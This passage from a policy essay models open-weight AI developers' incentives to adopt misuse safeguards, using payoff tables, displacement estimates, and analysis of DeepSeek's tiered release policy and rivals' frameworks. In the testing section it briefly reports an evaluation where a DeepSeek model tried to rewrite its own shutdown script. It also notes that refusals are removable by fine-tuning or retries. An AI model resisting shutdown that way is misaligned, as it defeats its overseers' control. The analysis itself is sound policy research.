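Nobody has measured x for a real safeguard. If each point lost on a 100-point test added 0.1 to x, then x would be about 1 for TAR, which caused a loss of roughly ten points. It would be less than 0.1 for data filtering, which caused an average loss of less than one point.

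The developer also gets something from its safeguard. It may win cautious customers such as banks, face fewer lawsuits, or simply care about preventing harm. Call this benefit r, measured in the same units as income. When x is 1, a developer's payoffs are:

| | Rival does not adopt | Rival adopts |
|---|---|---|
| Developer does not adopt | 50 | 73.1 |
| Developer adopts | 24.9 + r | 48 + r |

Adopting the safeguard costs the developer 23.1 in lost sales and 2 in building costs, or 25.1 in total, whatever its rival does. If r is above 25.1, the developer should therefore adopt it regardless of the rival's choice. If r is below 2, both developers are better off without the safeguard, even if they could agree to adopt it together.

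When r is between 2 and 25.1, they face a prisoner's dilemma. Each does better by not adopting the safeguard, whatever the other does, yet both would do better if both adopted it. If r is 10, for example, joint adoption gives each of them 58. But either could then earn 73.1 by dropping its safeguard, so both end up without one and earn 50 each.

When x is 0.1, the lone adopter keeps 47.5 percent of the market and adopting costs only 4.5. The prisoner's dilemma then exists only when r is between 2 and 4.5. A cheap enough safeguard therefore removes most of the commercial problem without an agreement between the developers.

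How much a developer loses by adopting the safeguard also depends on how much it values its market share. If the whole market is worth only 20 to a company that earns its money from chips or advertising, the company loses 6.6 by adopting when x is 1. But the payoffs for joint adoption are probably too high, because some users would go back to older versions without the safeguard or switch to closed models, leaving the developers to split a smaller market.

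### When the benefit depends on the rival

So far r has been the same whether or not the rival adopts. That is reasonable for benefits like winning a cautious bank's business, but some benefits arrive only if misuse falls. One is avoiding a ban on open weights. Mozilla reports that Washington debated a ban in the summer of 2026 and decided against it. A serious attack using any open model could revive the idea, and one developer's safeguard would do little to prevent such an attack if attackers could use its rival's model.

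Suppose, then, that r is 5 for a developer that adopts alone and 30 for each developer if both adopt. With x at 1, the payoffs become:

| | Rival does not adopt | Rival adopts |
|---|---|---|
| Developer does not adopt | 50 | 73.1 |
| Developer adopts | 29.9 | 78 |

The game now has two stable outcomes, in which neither developer gains by changing only its own choice. If neither has adopted the safeguard, going first would cut a developer's payoff from 50 to 29.9. If both have adopted it, dropping it would cut a developer's payoff from 78 to 73.1. Game theorists call this an assurance game or a stag hunt, after a story about hunters who can catch a stag only if all of them stay at their posts.

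Here, a developer that expects its rival to adopt the safeguard already prefers to adopt it too, so it needs only assurance that the rival will, not a threat of punishment. But in the prisoner's dilemma, a promise to adopt isn't enough, because each developer would gain by breaking its promise once the other had adopted.

This result depends on each developer's choice making a large difference to the shared benefit. If one developer's safeguard were enough to make a ban unlikely, the other developer would be equally protected from a ban without adopting a safeguard, and the game would look like a prisoner's dilemma again. It can be an assurance game because misusers can easily switch models, so the danger remains as long as one developer has no safeguard.

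### How much confidence a developer needs

Askell, Brundage and Hadfield (2019), in *The Role of Cooperation in Responsible AI Development*, worked out how much trust such decisions require. All three were at OpenAI at the time. They were worried that companies racing to build AI would underinvest in safety, and they used a general version of these tables. A company gets a if both cooperate, b if it cooperates alone, c if only its rival cooperates, and d if neither does. If it thinks its rival will cooperate with probability p, it should cooperate when:

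p × a + (1 − p) × b > p × c + (1 − p) × d

Putting in 78, 29.9, 73.1 and 50 gives a p of just over 0.80, so a developer should adopt only if it is more than 80 percent confident that its rival will too. Competitors, who may be in different countries, would find it hard to be that confident in each other.

Askell and colleagues list five things that make cooperation more likely. One is trust, which raises p, and the other four are changes to the payoffs: a larger gain from mutual cooperation, a smaller loss from cooperating alone, a smaller gain from exploiting a cooperative rival, and a worse result when nobody cooperates. In the example, raising the joint benefit from 30 to 40 lowers the required confidence from 80 to 57 percent. Halving x to 0.5 lowers it to 37 percent, because a better safeguard protects the lone adopter and leaves less for its rival to gain. At an x of 0.1, a developer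 with these benefits should adopt the safeguard even if it is certain that its rival won't.

Assurance becomes harder as the number of developers grows. If ten compete and the shared benefit appears only when all of them adopt the safeguard, each has to trust nine others. If each of the nine is 95 percent likely to adopt, and they decide independently, the chance that all nine do is 63 percent. Raising that chance to 80 percent would require each to be about 98 percent likely to adopt.

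Much of the 2019 analysis applies well to open weights. Misuse mostly harms people who never bought or downloaded the model, so the developer bears little of the harm. Askell and colleagues give the example of facial recognition. A company may want its system to be hard to misuse but still find that safeguards aren't worth the expense if it cannot be held liable, which is why Microsoft called for regulation requiring every company to invest in them.

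Open weights may also make it easier for developers to trust each other. A developer can download its rival's model, try to fine-tune the safeguard away, and see how long it lasts, which it could not do with a closed model. But this test is only possible after release. A developer has to decide on data filtering before its main training run, when it may know only what its rival has announced.

Other parts of the analysis fit open-weight models less well. Askell and colleagues mainly discuss a race in which caution slows developers down, whereas a durable safeguard lowers a model's quality or makes it harder to fine-tune. They also expect customers to provide some of the incentive for safety, as car buyers do when they pay more for a safer car. But most users of an open-weight model gain nothing directly from a safeguard against misuse, so they provide less incentive for it than for ordinary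 product safety.

### How many misusers one developer can stop

None of these payoffs shows how much misuse a safeguard prevents. That requires a separate calculation.

Suppose there are 100 misusers, 50 of whom use each developer's model. One developer adds a safeguard that nobody can remove. It blocks the 50 people using that developer's model, but 90 percent of them switch to the other model, so 45 continue and 5 stop. The 50 people already using the other model are unaffected. If the second developer then adds the safeguard too, and there is no suitable third model, the remaining 95 also have to stop.

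| Displacement | Misusers stopped by the first adopter | Additional misusers stopped by the second |
|---|---|---|
| 90 percent | 5 | 95 |
| 50 percent | 25 | 75 |
| 20 percent | 40 | 60 |

An imperfect safeguard stops fewer misusers. If half of the first developer's 50 misusers can remove it, they have no need to switch models. The safeguard blocks the other 25, but if 90 percent of them move to another developer's model, only two or three give up.

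Nobody has measured displacement between open models, but it must depend heavily on the rival's quality. AISI's *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?*, the source of the UK institute's July estimate, compared two open models on hacking. On 70 short tasks, Z.ai's GLM-5.2 matched closed models released four months before it, and DeepSeek's V4-Pro matched one released five months before it. The institute also had the models attempt a 32-step attack on a simulated company network, which it estimates would take a human expert about 20 hours. GLM-5.2 got as far as Claude Opus 4.5, the best closed model in November 2025, while V4-Pro did worse than a weaker closed model from two months earlier.

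Someone blocked from using GLM-5.2 could therefore switch to V4-Pro for a small hacking job without losing much, but would lose more on a long attack. Displacement from GLM-5.2 to V4-Pro might be 95 percent for small jobs and far lower for long attacks, so a single figure for all misuse would be misleading.

Price seems to be a weak obstacle to switching between GLM-5.2 and V4-Pro. AISI estimated that a long run on its simulated network cost $46 with GLM-5.2 and $1.19 with V4-Pro at the developers' listed prices. A misuser who switched to V4-Pro would have a worse tool but could afford many more attempts. Misusers are more likely to be discouraged by having to set up a new model or repeat a fine-tuning run on data that were hard to obtain.

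The effect of a misuser's skill is harder to predict. A skilled attacker can make up for a weaker model's mistakes and run it without help, so a safeguard on one model won't delay them for long. A beginner relies more on the model and may fail with a slightly worse one, but beginners often want help with easier tasks, which many models can provide. Displacement to other models is probably lowest among people attempting something well beyond their own ability who need the best available model to do it.

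The rival's own safeguards currently make misuse little harder. AISI found that V4-Pro occasionally refused hacking tasks but usually complied after a few more attempts. CAISI (2026), the US government's Center for AI Standards and Innovation, found that GLM-5.2 would help develop working cyberattacks and blocked fewer sensitive biology questions than American models did. According to The Decoder, Moonshot's Kimi K3 assisted with offensive hacking without objecting when the two institutes jointly tested it.

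### A leader with no comparable rival

Adopting a safeguard alone makes the most sense for a developer whose model is well ahead of every other open model, because few users will switch until a rival catches up.

In an invented example, ten people a month try to use the leading open model for serious attacks. While the model leads, only 20 percent of those it blocks can carry out their attack with a rival model instead, but this rises to 90 percent once the lead ends. With no lead, a durable safeguard would stop 12 of the year's 120 attempts. A six-week lead raises that to about 22, and a three-month lead to 33.

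Recent leads among open models have been short. CAISI judged GLM-5.2 probably the most capable open model when Z.ai released it on June 16, 2026. Moonshot's Kimi K3 then beat it at hacking, according to The Decoder. Moonshot had said it would release K3's weights at the end of July. If it did, Z.ai's lead at hacking lasted about six weeks. By October the best open model at hacking was GLM-5.3, also from Z.ai.

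The margins between leading open models can also be small. In April 2026, Z.ai and Moonshot released leading open models within two weeks of each other. The models scored 149.9 and 151.6 on a capabilities index that Epoch AI, a research organisation, compiles from many tests. The margin of error was several points, so it is not clear that either was ahead. In Mozilla's September ranking, the four models immediately below the closed leaders were all open, counting any whose developers had promised the weights but not yet published them.

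The gap between countries is larger. *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?* (Raschka, 2026) measures how far each leading open model lags by finding when a publicly available closed model first matched its score. On December 3, Moonshot's Kimi K3.1 Pro was 93 days behind the closed frontier, and Amazon's Ergo, the best American open model, was 177 days behind, a difference of about three months. A durable safeguard on Ergo alone would offer little protection, since misusers could download a more capable Chinese model. A safeguard on Kimi K3.1 Pro might offer protection for up to three months before an American open model caught up, but for less time if another Chinese developer caught up first.

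### How far open models trail closed ones

Closed models also compete with open ones, but a safeguard in an open model is more likely to lose customers to them than to push misuse onto them. A company annoyed by the safeguard can buy access to a closed model, while a criminal would also have to get past the provider's monitoring or buy access through an illicit reseller. The gap between open and closed models is mainly useful for estimating how long it will be before an ability that only closed models have becomes available without such protections.

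Estimates of the gap between open and closed models range from three to seven months, partly because they measure different abilities. Lambert (2026), in *Reading today's open-closed performance gap*, expects open models to always be catching up and warns that describing the gap as a single distance hides which capabilities each model has. Hacking is the clearest example, since open models often lag further behind in it than in general ability. Barry, in *Open-weight AI models are 6-7 months behind on cyber*, uses a version of Epoch AI's index made to measure hacking ability.

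| Estimate | Ability | Lag of the best open models |
|---|---|---|
| Epoch AI, May 2026 | General | 4 months on average since January |
| CAISI, July 2026 | General | 6 months for GLM-5.2 |
| Mozilla, September 2026 | Length of tasks a model can complete | About 4.4 months |
| Raschka, December 2026 | General | 3 months |
| AISI, July 2026 | Hacking | 4 to 7 months |
| CAISI, July 2026 | Hacking | 4 months for GLM-5.2 |
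| Barry, October 2026 | Hacking | 6 to 7 months |

It is hard to say whether the gap is closing. AISI measured a lag of 6 to 10 months in hacking for most of 2025, so its July figure was an improvement for open models. But it cautioned that open models might not match the large jumps that two closed models, Mythos Preview and GPT-5.5, made in April. Barry's later estimate is longer, which may mean that closed models have pulled ahead again, though the two organisations used different tests.

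The measured gap also depends on the date of measurement. Kimi K3.1 Pro was 64 days behind when Moonshot released it on November 4 and 93 days behind a month later, because no better open model had come out. Raschka also notes that laboratories may have had private models at the same level earlier, which would make the true gap longer.

### What a few months are worth

The value of a delay depends on whether anyone can use it to reduce the danger. AISI describes the gap as preparation time, in which defenders with access to the best closed models can find and fix weaknesses before attackers get similar abilities without the safeguards. A few weeks can help. Epoch AI's *Open-weight models* describes an October 2026 experiment in which GLM-5.3 built working attacks on six versions of Firefox, for about $1,000 each, from security fixes that the browser's developers had published but not yet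 sent to users. If a safeguard delayed that ability by six weeks, the developers could use the time to shorten the interval between publishing a fix and delivering it.

The same six-week delay would help much less against a biological threat if the defence were a new vaccine or a better system for detecting outbreaks. A leader's safeguard might still be worthwhile if every new leading model had one, since the successive delays would keep the most capable models continuously safeguarded. But all the leading developers would have to take part, which brings back the problem of assurance.

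A lead protects a developer commercially only if it is large. In the payoff model, suppose the leader's quality advantage is 1 on the same scale as x, which gives it 73.1 percent of the market. A safeguard that lowers its quality by 1 cancels the advantage and reduces its share to 50 percent. The leader loses 23.1 percentage points, the same as an adopter that started level with its rival. If the advantage is 3, the same safeguard reduces the leader's share only from 95.3 to 88.1 percent. Developers that lead by a point or two for a few weeks get little of this protection.

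DeepSeek's December 2026 risk policy would require extra analysis before the company released a model that matched or beat the best open model in a dangerous area, according to 观察者网's *DeepSeek首次写明什么情况不开源* (2026). The document had disappeared from the company's website by the next day.

### Racing to the Precipice

The idea that a larger lead allows more caution goes back to *Racing to the Precipice* (Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, 2013), which models several teams racing to build the first very powerful AI. Each team has a capability drawn at random between 0 and a maximum μ, and chooses a safety level between 0 (no precautions) and 1 (complete safety). The team with the highest score, capability minus safety, wins.

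The winner's safety level is also the probability that its AI works as intended. If it does, the winner gets 1 and every other team gets 1 − e, where e is the teams' enmity (unrelated to the e in the logit formula). If the AI fails, every team gets 0. At an enmity of 0, a team doesn't mind who wins, and at 1 it considers a rival's success as bad as a disaster.

When all the teams know one another's capabilities, the leader's safety depends on its lead over the second team:

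leader's safety = lead ÷ enmity, up to a maximum of 1

Suppose the leader chooses safety level s. The second team can overtake it only by choosing a level lower than s by at least the size of the lead, so winning is worth at most s − lead to the second team. Letting the leader win is worth s × (1 − e), where e is the enmity between the teams. The two values are equal when s = lead / e, and the second team then has no reason to cut its safety further. With a lead of 0.3, the leader chooses a safety level of 0.3 at maximum enmity (e = 1) and 0.6 if enmity is halved.

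More competitors make disaster more likely in this version, because the top two teams tend to be closer together. At maximum enmity and a μ of 1, the probability of disaster is 67 percent with two teams and 83 percent with five. If skill matters more relative to cutting corners (a μ of 2), the risk with two teams falls to 42 percent. Armstrong and colleagues also found that teams take the fewest risks when none of them knows any team's capability, including its own. For two teams at maximum enmity and a μ of 1, this ignorance lowers the risk from 67 to 50 percent.

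Open-weight developers can download and test one another's models, so they are close to the full-information case. They also have many competitors and usually small leads. For each of these reasons, the 2013 model predicts little spending on costly safeguards, which is consistent with how few developers document any.

In the 2013 model, only the winner's safety matters, because the race ends when the first AI appears. Open-weight models, however, remain available side by side, so a misuser can choose the one with the weakest safeguards among those capable enough for the job. Strong safeguards on the leading model may therefore achieve little if the second-best model is capable enough and has no safeguards. The 2013 model also treats a disaster as equally bad for every team, which gives each a strong selfish reason for caution, but a developer whose open-weight model helps someone commit a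 crime may hardly suffer at all.

### What changes when developers meet again

Open-weight developers release new models every few months, and their race has no obvious end. Askell and colleagues point out that repetition makes cooperation easier, because each company can reward or punish the other for what it did last time. Repeated play can turn a prisoner's dilemma into something more like a stag hunt.

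Under the original payoffs, with x at 1 and r at 15, two developers that both keep their safeguards earn 63 each per release. If one drops its safeguard, it earns 73.1 for a single release, but if its rival responds by dropping its own for good, both earn 50 from then on. Keeping the safeguard is then more profitable if the developer values income from each release at more than about 44 percent of the same income from the release before. If r is only 5, the threshold rises to 87 percent, and a company that is short of money or unsure of its future may not value later income that highly.

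Such uncertainty is common in this market, and a developer that fears falling as fast as Meta did has little reason to protect its relationship with rivals. Retaliation would also mean publishing a powerful model without a durable safeguard. The unprotected copies stay in circulation, so much of the harm falls on the public rather than the rival.

Mistakes are another danger. A safeguard might fail because its developer tested it badly, and a rival could take the failure for deliberate cheating. Askell and colleagues suggest that some forgiveness helps prevent such a misunderstanding from starting a cycle of distrust. Independent checking should help too. Their paper compares two industry safety schemes, one run by American nuclear power companies and one by chemical companies. The nuclear scheme is generally considered more successful, possibly because a government regulator can monitor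 it and impose penalties.

### The advantage of going second

The first developer to adopt a durable safeguard in a popular model would also show how many users leave as a result, which nobody yet knows. If few left, its rivals would learn that x is small and might adopt the safeguard for their own reasons. If many left, the example would discourage them, as the protests over Stable Diffusion 2.0 may have done. A lone adopter that directly stops only 5 misusers could therefore stop many more by influencing its rivals, but it cannot be sure whether it will encourage or discourage them.

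Methods may also become cheaper after someone has used them. Suppose the first adopter spends 2 on a safeguard with an x of 1, then publishes its filters, training code and mistakes. A second developer uses these to build a better version for 0.5 with an x of 0.5. Adopting then costs the second developer 12.7 instead of 25.1. If r is 15, it should adopt the safeguard regardless of what its rival does, although the same r was too low to justify adoption by the first developer.

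Each developer would therefore prefer another to go first. Askell and colleagues note that companies entering a market late can often copy the leader's research and learn from its experience, and that these advantages may outweigh those of being early. They see this as a reason to doubt that AI companies will always race for speed. But it also means that a developer can save money by waiting to adopt a safeguard, and if every developer waits, nobody produces the cheaper method.

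Joint research is one way to avoid this problem. Askell and colleagues recommend that companies work together on safety problems whose solutions they could all use, as long as they comply with competition law and still compete in other respects. Hedlin proposes similar cooperation between governments, in which the United States would share new safeguard methods with China as it once shared nuclear safety technology with the Soviet Union. He also thinks the two countries would agree on common standards more easily if both had leading open models, because they would then be making comparable concessions. If only China had such models, it might see an American proposal as an attempt to hold back its industry.

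## Release rules that depend on what rivals have released

Some developers deal with the risk of acting alone by tying their precautions to what rivals have released. They take expensive precautions when a model would give misusers something new, and relax them when a comparable rival model is already available. DeepSeek wrote such a rule for its open weights in December 2026. OpenAI and other developers of closed models have adopted clauses that can have a similar effect.

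### Marginal-risk reasoning

These rules rest on marginal risk, which is the difference between two forecasts:

marginal risk = expected harm with the release − expected harm without it

Suppose 100 criminals already use a rival's open model to write attack code. A developer then releases a model that suits them slightly better, so all 100 switch to it, and 3 people who had failed with the old model start using it too. The new model is now used in 103 people's crimes, but its marginal risk comes only from the 3 newcomers and from any extra damage the other 100 can do with a better tool. If the developer had added a perfect safeguard, the 100 would have kept using the old model.

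Kapoor, Bommasani and colleagues set out a method for such estimates in *On the Societal Impact of Open Foundation Models* (2024). An analyst first describes a specific threat, then works out how serious it already is without open models and how well existing defences handle it. The analyst then looks for evidence that open models make the threat worse, asks how hard the added risk would be to defend against, and lists the assumptions behind the answer. Kapoor and colleagues thought the research at the time was insufficient to say how much risk open models added.

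OpenAI made this kind of comparison before releasing gpt-oss and found that other open models came close to its deliberately corrupted version on most biological tests. That was a fair reason to think the release would change little. But the comparison would have given the same result if all the models, including OpenAI's, had been dangerous.

### DeepSeek's tiers

DeepSeek published a 12-page summary of its risk policy on December 3, 2026. The document disappeared from the company's website the next day, so 观察者网 worked from copies users had saved. It is unclear whether DeepSeek has withdrawn the policy or only the document.

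The policy covers four areas of risk:

- cyberattacks, especially large-scale ones
- chemical and biological weapons, at any stage from design to use
- harmful manipulation, which means persuading or deceiving large numbers of people or a few important decision-makers
- loss of control, in which people can no longer reliably steer, modify or shut down a model

DeepSeek compares each new model with the strongest models that anyone can download and with the leading closed models, which people can use only through a controlled service. According to TechNode's *DeepSeek sets safety conditions for releasing its most capable model weights* (2026), the company rates the model separately in each area rather than overall. A model can therefore have an ordinary rating for biology and a high one for hacking.

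| Tier | Ability in the risk area | Conditions for publishing the weights |
|---|---|---|
| L1 | Below the strongest open-weight model | The standard safety assessment |
| L2 | Equal to or above the strongest open-weight model, but below the leading closed models | A red-line analysis, mitigations, testing without service-level filters, consideration of a phased release, and approval from an ethics committee |
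| L3 | Equal to or above the leading closed models | A red-line analysis that shows a documented safety margin, and approval from the committee |

A red line is a level of risk that DeepSeek treats as unacceptable. The company takes its red lines from a framework by the Shanghai AI Laboratory and Concordia AI, a Chinese safety organisation. Each red line combines where people will use the model, who might misuse it, and what it would enable them to do.

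DeepSeek can also refuse to publish a model in any tier if it judges the remaining risk unacceptable. 凤凰网科技's *DeepSeek发布AI系统性风险管理政策 明确高风险模型开源红线* (2026) lists other options, including pausing the release, substituting a different version and removing the dangerous ability.

The rule is strictest when DeepSeek has the leading open model. In the payoff model, that is when a safeguard prevents the most misuse and, if the lead is large, drives away the fewest users. When DeepSeek is behind, it can publish on much the same terms as its rivals.

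L3 will rarely apply while open models trail closed ones by several months. If it applies and DeepSeek can't show a safety margin, the company could still offer the model through its paid service. ChinaTechNews' *DeepSeek Isn't Ditching Open-Source AI* (2026) points out that users abroad would then have to run older or less risky models on their own machines.

### Testing and mitigations

DeepSeek plans to test each model without its hosted service's filters before publishing it. In a recent evaluation by Concordia AI, one DeepSeek model tried to rewrite its own shutdown script in 40 percent of trials without the provider's filters and 12 percent with them, ChinaTechNews reports. People who download the weights get the model without the filters, so the higher figure is the relevant one for an open release.

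Turning off the filters still leaves the model's trained refusals in place, so testing this way shows only what an ordinary downloader gets. OpenAI went further with gpt-oss by training the model to comply with harmful requests before measuring what it could do. This shows what a competent attacker could get from the model after a few hours of work. If DeepSeek only turns off the filters, it may underestimate the dangerous capabilities of a model that usually refuses harmful requests.

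刘 reports that DeepSeek's policy also distinguishes a model that can deceive people from one that is inclined to do so as well. This distinction makes sense for loss of control, where the danger is the model's own behaviour, but it is less reassuring for misuse, because an attacker can change a model's inclinations by fine-tuning it.

At L2, DeepSeek prioritizes mitigations that still work after release, according to 智东西's *刚刚，DeepSeek改写规则！不是所有模型都能开源* (2026). This part of the policy comes closest to requiring a durable safeguard. For the model itself, the policy lists screening and filtering the training data, followed by reinforcement learning and supervised fine-tuning on carefully labelled examples. For open weights, it adds a model card, terms of use that prohibit the four kinds of harm, and monitoring of public reports after release.

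Tamper-resistance training is not on the list, and DeepSeek could meet the L2 condition without it. Data filtering would be the most natural choice, since it lasts longer than refusal training and has little downside for most users. But DeepSeek could also argue that ordinary refusals "still work" after release, because they do for everyone who doesn't try to remove them. The condition would be much stronger if DeepSeek had to show that a mitigation survives a stated amount of hostile fine-tuning.

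### What DeepSeek decides for itself

ChinaTechNews reports that DeepSeek relies on expert judgement instead of numerical limits and has not promised to publish its full safety-margin analyses. DeepSeek does promise a statement in each model card that gives the risk areas covered, a summary of the results and the reasons for release. Outsiders could check an L1 rating for hacking by downloading the model and its strongest open rival and running the same tests on both. An L3 model's safety margin would be much harder to check, because it depends on how DeepSeek's staff imagine an attack unfolding.

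DeepSeek's ethics committee has at least seven members, from the management, safety, legal, policy, model, product and operations teams. Yicai Global's *China's DeepSeek Releases AI Risk Management Policy* reports that the committee may invite outside experts when necessary. DeepSeek also keeps its model evaluators separate from the staff who manage releases. That should protect the evaluators from some pressure, but the final decision still belongs to people inside a company that competes on its most capable models.

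刘 doubts that companies will keep voluntary promises when safety conflicts with commercial interests. The tiers make such conflicts rarer because they require little of DeepSeek when it is behind. But when it is ahead, it would have to weigh a committee's concerns against a lead that may last only six weeks.

### The moving baseline

Comparing a model to its rivals is a problem because the standard changes whenever a rival releases something. Suppose the best open model scores 80 on a test of hacking ability and the best closed model scores 120. A developer using DeepSeek's tiers has two unreleased models, which score 95 and 125. A rival then releases an open model that scores 100 and has no durable safeguard, and another company later launches a closed model that scores 135.

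| | Best open model | Best closed model | Tier of the model at 95 | Tier of the model at 125 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| At first | 80 | 120 | L2 | L3 |
| After the rival's open release | 100 | 120 | L1 | L3 |
| After the new closed model | 100 | 135 | L1 | L2 |

The rival's release moves the model at 95 from L2 to L1, even though the model is as dangerous as before. Its developer no longer needs a red-line analysis or the committee's approval, and has no reason under the rule to add a lasting safeguard. The open baseline can rise but will almost never fall, because nobody can recall published weights.

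There is a good argument for relaxing the rule here. Misusers can already download a model at 100, so a safeguard on the model at 95 would stop only those who couldn't or wouldn't switch. If the safeguard also drove away legitimate users, the developer would lose them while protecting hardly anyone.

The last row is harder to defend. A model at 125 is still far ahead of anything people can download, so publishing it would give misusers as much new ability as before. The new closed model isn't a good substitute for them, because its provider can monitor accounts and block requests. Yet the closed model's launch moves the model at 125 from L3 to L2, where the policy no longer explicitly forbids publication without a documented safety margin. Marginal-risk reasoning justifies comparing open models with other open models, but it is a weak reason to relax a rule because closed models have improved.

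Something like the second row may already have happened. Z.ai's GLM-5.2 was better at hacking than DeepSeek's V4-Pro in AISI's tests, and CAISI found that GLM-5.2 would help develop working cyberattacks. Under the December policy, DeepSeek could have rated any new model with V4-Pro's hacking ability as L1 from the day Z.ai published GLM-5.2.

A weaker model can still add risk, however. V4-Pro's much lower price would let an attacker make many more attempts, and a criminal can run smaller models on an ordinary computer. A rating based only on ability would miss both risks. DeepSeek could consider price and size when it estimates marginal risk, but neither would move a model out of L1.

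Restraint by rivals would have the opposite effect. 观察者网 reports that Alibaba and Tencent recently announced steps to reduce the hacking ability of their advanced models because of the risks of open weights. If the best open model stayed at 80 as a result, the model at 95 would remain in L2 and its developer would still have to take extra care. Under DeepSeek's rule, caution by some developers therefore leads to caution by others, which could help them reach the joint outcome in the assurance game. But the baseline depends on the strongest open model on the market, so a single release from Z.ai could cancel the effect of Alibaba's and Tencent's restraint.

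The rule may also encourage developers to wait. A developer whose model is slightly ahead could hold it back for a few weeks until a rival publishes something stronger, then release it as L1. The delay would have some safety value, but the developer would have avoided the durable safeguard. Most companies would probably rather launch the leading model, since much of the attention goes to whoever is first.

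### Red lines and cumulative contribution

Two parts of DeepSeek's policy could limit this slide. The first is the red-line analysis. A red line describes a level of danger, so a rival's release doesn't have to move it. In the example, if DeepSeek set the red line for hacking at 90, the models at 95 and 125 would both be over it regardless of what rivals had released.

However, DeepSeek requires the red-line analysis only at L2 and above. Once the rival's release moves the model at 95 into L1, the company no longer has to do the analysis, even though that is when an absolute limit would be most useful. The company could close this gap by doing the analysis for every model above a fixed level of ability. Its staff would still have to decide whether the rival's model counts as part of the environment in which people will use theirs. If it does, the red-line analysis will itself rely on marginal-risk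 reasoning.

The second is a record of how much each model contributes to the total danger. For every harm it identifies, DeepSeek notes the severity, likelihood, uncertainty, and marginal and cumulative contributions, according to 智东西. The cumulative contribution matters because small marginal contributions from every developer can still add up to a large danger.

In the earlier example of 100 misusers and two equally good models, each developer could stop only 5 by acting alone. Each could truthfully report a marginal contribution of 5. These contributions add up to 10, but the two models together support all 100 misusers. Someone who read only the marginal figures would conclude that neither release mattered much.

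A record of cumulative contribution would reveal the other 90 if it covered every open model on the market. A record of only DeepSeek's releases would show how risk builds up from one version to the next but would miss the misusers who move between companies. Recording the figure also doesn't oblige DeepSeek to act on it. The record would have more effect if a large enough cumulative contribution triggered a red-line analysis at L1, or led DeepSeek to approach the other developers about acting together.

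### Competitor clauses in other companies' frameworks

OpenAI uses its Preparedness Framework to decide which safeguards its models need. A model rated High for biological capability keeps that rating whatever other companies do. But the April 2025 version allows OpenAI to reduce the safeguards it requires if another developer releases a High or Critical model without comparable protection. OpenAI must first confirm that this has happened and judge that the reduction would not meaningfully increase the overall risk of severe harm. It must also announce the change publicly and keep its own safeguards more protective than the other developer's.

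OpenAI's rule is stricter than DeepSeek's in one respect, because OpenAI has to make a deliberate exception and defend it in public, whereas DeepSeek's requirements fall automatically when a rival moves ahead. OpenAI's promise to remain more protective than the rival adds little if the rival has no safeguards, since even minimal safeguards would satisfy it. Most of the protection comes from the condition about overall risk, which OpenAI assesses itself.

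The October 2024 version of Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy had a similar clause. If another company passed a dangerous level of capability without equivalent safeguards, Anthropic might lower its own requirements, reasoning that it would add little risk. It would then acknowledge the overall danger and press the US government to regulate. When Anthropic rewrote the policy in February 2026, it separated the measures it would take alone from those it recommended for the whole industry.

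Google DeepMind made much the same distinction in the February 2025 version of its Frontier Safety Framework. It reasoned that some precautions do society little good unless every relevant developer takes them, and warned that whether it adopted them might depend on what others did.

Meta's Frontier AI Framework of February 2025 includes a comparison with rivals in its definition of the highest risk level. A model reaches that level if it would "uniquely enable" someone to carry out one of the catastrophic attacks on a list. A model can hardly meet that standard if a rival's model already enables the same attack. Meta therefore needed no separate clause about competitors, and it would not have to announce an exception if a rival's release changed its assessment.

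These clauses are less risky for a company that keeps its weights private. If OpenAI relaxed a filter on a hosted model and later decided that it had misjudged a rival, it could restore the filter for every user. An open-weight developer that left out a durable safeguard because of a similar misjudgment could not add it to copies people had already downloaded. It therefore needs better evidence about the rival's model before it relaxes a safeguard, and should consider that the rival's model may be harder to misuse than it first appears.

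### The EU's comparison with safe models

The EU's General-Purpose AI Code of Practice, a voluntary guide from July 2025 to complying with the AI Act, also lets a company do less work to assess a new model if the model is "similarly safe or safer" than a reference model. For example, the company can forgo independent evaluators. To qualify, the new model must score no higher than the reference on relevant tests, apart from a negligible margin, and must not differ from it in ways that create new dangers.

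The code differs from DeepSeek's rule mainly in which models can serve as the reference. A reference model should normally have undergone a full risk assessment that found its risks acceptable. Models on the market before the code appeared can also qualify, unless the company has reasonable grounds to think their risks are unacceptable. The company must also know enough about the reference model's design and safeguards, which will often limit the company to its own earlier models.

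In the worked example, the rival's unsafeguarded model at 100 would not qualify unless it had passed such an assessment. The developer of the model at 95 would have to compare it with the older model at 80, assuming that one qualified. Because the new model is more capable, the developer would have to do the full assessment, so the rival's careless release would not lower the standard for others.

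But this approach doesn't solve the problem that led developers to compare themselves with rivals. If the assessment showed that the model at 95 needed a durable safeguard, the developer would have to add one even though people who wanted to misuse a model could download the one at 100. The developer might lose customers and stop very few attacks.

The case for waiving a safeguard once a comparable rival model is available is strong when the safeguard makes a model much worse at ordinary tasks, as TAR does. It is much weaker for a safeguard with few drawbacks, such as filtering dangerous biology out of the training data. A developer could keep safeguards like filtering in every tier and waive only those with large drawbacks when rivals release comparable models.

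That would also suit the way developers train models. A company learns a model's tier only when the model is nearly finished, by comparing it with what rivals have published by then. If DeepSeek waited for an L2 rating before filtering, it would have to repeat much of the training.

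## Measures that change the cost of adopting first

In the payoff model with x at 1, a developer that adds a durable safeguard alone loses 25.1, nearly all of it in sales. Governments, funders and customers can reduce that loss by making the safeguard less burdensome for users. They can also reward developers that adopt it or penalise those that don't. But misusers can still download a rival's model, so a measure meant to reduce displacement has to apply to the rival too.

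### Research on cheaper safeguards

Casper and colleagues think companies have limited incentives to develop robust safeguards for open weights, and that the work is not very attractive to researchers either. Enough tampering will defeat any safeguard, so a researcher takes a large risk for a modest reward. A company must also expect rivals to copy whatever it publishes. These are common reasons to fund research with public or charitable money. Özcan and colleagues want both public and charitable funders to support research on these safeguards, and warn that protections such as TAR may otherwise go unused.

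In the payoff model, the money helps most when it is spent on improving the safeguard itself. Paying the developer's building costs would save it 2 out of 25.1, while halving the quality loss, to x = 0.5, would save it 10.9.

Data filtering is the best evidence that such research can succeed. O'Brien and colleagues, who worked at a non-profit, a government institute and a university, found a filter that took little compute and barely lowered general ability. But they used small models and did not measure how filtering affects later fine-tuning on ordinary tasks. A funder could pay someone to train a competitive model with and without the filter, fine-tune both versions on the same ordinary tasks and publish the difference in performance. This would give developers a much better idea of how many users they might lose by filtering.

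Casper and colleagues suggest that developers could improve tamper-resistance training by running it for longer, starting it during pretraining, or simulating a wider range of attacks. Developers could also make filters more precise. The researchers acknowledge that training after pretraining may never completely remove some kinds of knowledge.

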